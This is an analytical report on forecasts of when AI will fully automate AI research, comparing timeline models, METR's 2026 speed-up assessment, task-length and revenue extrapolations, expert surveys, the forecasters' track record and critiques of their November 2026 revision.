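| Current uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32 | September 2028 |

All the dates in the table fall within a 20-month range, which is narrow compared with earlier forecasts. But the calculation depends on surveys of AI companies' employees. The group reasons that if employees exaggerate by a constant amount, the growth rate may still be right. If the exaggeration grew over time, the date would be too early.

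The full model combines this method with the time horizon and company revenue, another indicator of how useful AI is. The August version also added the time companies need to train a new model, which made very fast progress after full automation less likely. From then on, the group's forecasts also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

### The November 2026 revision

METR's assessment of Anthropic came out less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from it that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. All of the forecasters now think one will probably arrive during 2027, and they put the chance of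 top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

They checked the new date with several methods.

| What the method extends | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| The AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| AI's research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
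| The share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| A simple feedback model by Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The February date comes from running the model with many combinations of parameter values and keeping only the runs that match METR's result. This is a reasonable way to learn from a measurement, but it selects unusual runs. In the median run kept, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026. In these runs, further automation also speeds up progress, an effect that most of the simpler methods leave out. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later, because progress in many of the previously kept runs was even faster than that.

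The straight-line method starts from a lower level of taste and assumes that AI's pace of improvement stays constant. It gives July 2027 with central parameter values, or September if those values vary. The two dates in the next row depend on how AI's help grew over the past year. The trend leads to December if staff reports of that help are accurate, or to July if AI gave almost no help a year ago, because all of the speed-up would then be recent.

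The labour uplift method gives the latest date because it assumes steady exponential growth with no feedback. Lifland and colleagues think this is probably too conservative, though they note that employees may overstate how much AI helps them.

The forecast date can depend heavily on the shape of the curve, as the row for Anthropic's automation levels shows. AI led 1% of the research in March 2026, a figure that Chan and colleagues cite, and 26% in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in November 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve reaches 95% in February 2027 and 99% in April. Neither curve takes into account that the last few per cent may be the hardest. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which AI leads the research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of the year.

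The similarity of the dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic and several use the same assessment. If Anthropic's progress was temporarily fast, or if its index exaggerates the change, most of the dates are too early.

### Forecasts without a growth model

Chan and colleagues give mid-2028 as the date when AI will complete projects of several months, which matches the latest date in the table. They extend the trend in time horizons and use no growth equation. If AI can now complete a task that takes an expert one eight-hour day, the time horizon has to double six times to reach a three-month project, which takes about 500 working hours. That takes 18 months if the horizon doubles every three months, or three and a half years at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. A year-long project requires two more doublings.

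The shape of the trend is uncertain. Kokotajlo found in December 2025 that replacing an accelerating trend in task lengths with a steady exponential one moved the forecast for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. Using the shorter recent doubling time brought the exponential forecast back to 2030. In Epoch AI's comparison of trends, two straight lines with a break between them best predicted the time horizon and two other measures. This supports using the faster recent rate, but not assuming that the rate will keep rising. An S-shaped curve also looks exponential at first, so past exponential growth doesn't rule out a slowdown.

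Performance on test tasks may also overstate what AI can do in a company. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as those based on work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those based on work inside Google. At one doubling every three months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 15 months, which would move a forecast of mid-2028 to autumn 2029. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the delay could be longer. But companies' internal tasks may not match METR's in difficulty or how clearly they are specified, so the ratio isn't a direct measure of the delay.

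Extrapolating AI companies' revenue gives another date without a model of research. At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Every earlier fast-growing industry levelled off long before that point, and a company could automate its own research without earning nearly that much.

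Other forecasts come from surveys. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast by 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. The survey also asked how hypothetical test results would change their views, for example if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. With only 18 participants, the gap between the groups is rough evidence at best. The question was about the pace of progress, so the answers do not give a date for full automation.

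Survey answers depend on wording too. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. The median for full automation of all occupations was 2116, although machines that could do every task could presumably do every job.

### Which assumptions move the dates

The forecasts use different milestones, so comparing how much each date changes with its assumptions is more useful than averaging the dates.

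| Change in assumption | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Software efficiency grows 200% a year instead of 30% | A millionfold rise in effective compute takes about 3 years less |
| Task lengths grow exponentially instead of ever faster | Kokotajlo's automated coder arrives 5 years later |
| Task lengths double every 7 months instead of every 3 | Growth from one-day to three-month tasks takes 2 years longer |
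| Current coding uplift is 1.2 instead of 4 | Automated coder arrives about 20 months later |
| Experiments need compute | The coding milestone of *AI 2027* arrives about 1 year later |
| Required task length is 1 year instead of 3 | Automated coder arrives about 6 months sooner at one doubling every 4 months |
| Returns to research after full automation are higher or lower | No effect on when full automation arrives |

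The forecast date depends most on how AI's abilities grow, especially on whether growth is exponential or faster. The growth equation matters less for close dates, because diminishing returns and feedback need time to build up. They have that time if full automation is 15 years away, but have little if the current level of automation and its recent rate of change put full automation one year away.

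This also explains why forecasters with very different views of an intelligence explosion can agree on the date of full automation. Davidson, for example, now expects full automation sooner than before, but thinks whether progress would then keep accelerating "could still go either way". Another forecaster could expect an explosion, but only after several more decades of automation.

### How well the forecasts have done

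The group's April 2025 scenario is specific enough to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the figure to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that progression would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

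The average hid how far the scenario missed on the measure closest to AI research. Second Thoughts, a publication about AI, points out that in the early 2026 assessment, AI's uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised the average. In November, Lifland and colleagues placed the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. AI improved in between, but such a large change in nine months also shows how uncertain these measurements are.

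The group's dates have moved in both directions.

| Published | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, median settings of the old model | January 2027 |
| December 2025 | The same milestone, median settings of the new model | December 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's estimate | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's estimate | Mid-2028 |
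| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo's estimate | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, all of the forecasters | During 2027 |

The move to later dates in December 2025 came mainly from fixing the timeline model. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* had already objected to the old model from outside, and held that even an updated version answered only some of its objections. The moves to earlier dates in 2026 came mostly from new evidence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives faster growth in task lengths as one reason. Another was the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, which impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the task length required for an automated coder from three years to one. In December, he had thought that progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two.

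Most other forecasters also expected too little progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who had expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months to come true would have done well.

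This record is a reason to distrust forecasts that assume a sudden return to slower progress. But it mostly covers near-term measures such as benchmarks and revenue. No forecast of full automation has reached its date yet, apart from very old ones such as Moravec's for 2010, so the record provides little evidence about how hard the last tasks will be to automate.

### Revising a model after one surprising measurement

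A forecaster who gives an event less than a 4% chance and then sees evidence for it should raise that estimate. The size of the increase should depend on how often such evidence would appear even if the event were not going to happen.

Suppose that an assessment like METR's would find a speed-up of at least 1.7 in 70% of cases where there really was one, and in 10% of cases where there was not. Starting from 4%, the chance that the speed-up is real becomes:

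(0.04 × 0.7) / (0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.1) = about 23%

If the assessment were wrong in only 2% of cases without such a speed-up, the chance would be 59%. If the forecaster had trusted the model too much and should have started from 15%, even the less reliable assessment would raise the chance to 55%. These error rates are illustrative, but they show that a single surprising result can justify a moderate to large revision.

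Keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 figure treats it as certain. METR's own range is wide, and its lower end implies an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.2. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz. A better calculation would weight each simulation by how well it fits METR's whole range, so that slower runs would still count. The group's overall forecast is more cautious than the February date, but it relies on METR's report more than on any other source.

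*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the forecasters changed their forecasts too much. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep using the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, those answers imply that AI makes each researcher only about 1.3 times as fast and raises the overall pace by 10% to 12%.

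OpenAI's figure may be too low for Anthropic, because GPT-5.2 already gave researchers some help and the two companies use different AI models. But Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric", and forecasters who revise their dates after a high measurement at one company should also be willing to revise them after a low one at another.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, objects from the other side that many people should have revised their dates months earlier, because the companies were already reporting rapid gains. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5. On this view, METR's assessment was the latest in a series of signs, though most of them came from Anthropic. Mowshowitz still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence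 that year as the baseline.

Two facts support accepting part of the revision. Kokotajlo had written in December 2025 that a reliable trend in coding uplift would be better evidence than task lengths and would prompt new parameter estimates, so the group did not choose its preferred evidence only after seeing the result. The straight-line and automation-share methods also give a date of 2027 without using the AI Futures Model. But the group published quickly, warned of possible errors, and could not settle on why the model had been so wrong. Until the group can explain the error, a date from the filtered model depends on a structure under which the observed speed-up was very unlikely.

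The case for moving the date of top-expert-dominating AI is weaker. Tadepalli points out that METR measured progress in AI research, whereas mastering other fields may require data that AI companies can't produce on their own computers. A forecaster could therefore expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 but think AI will take much longer to match top experts in medicine, law or engineering.
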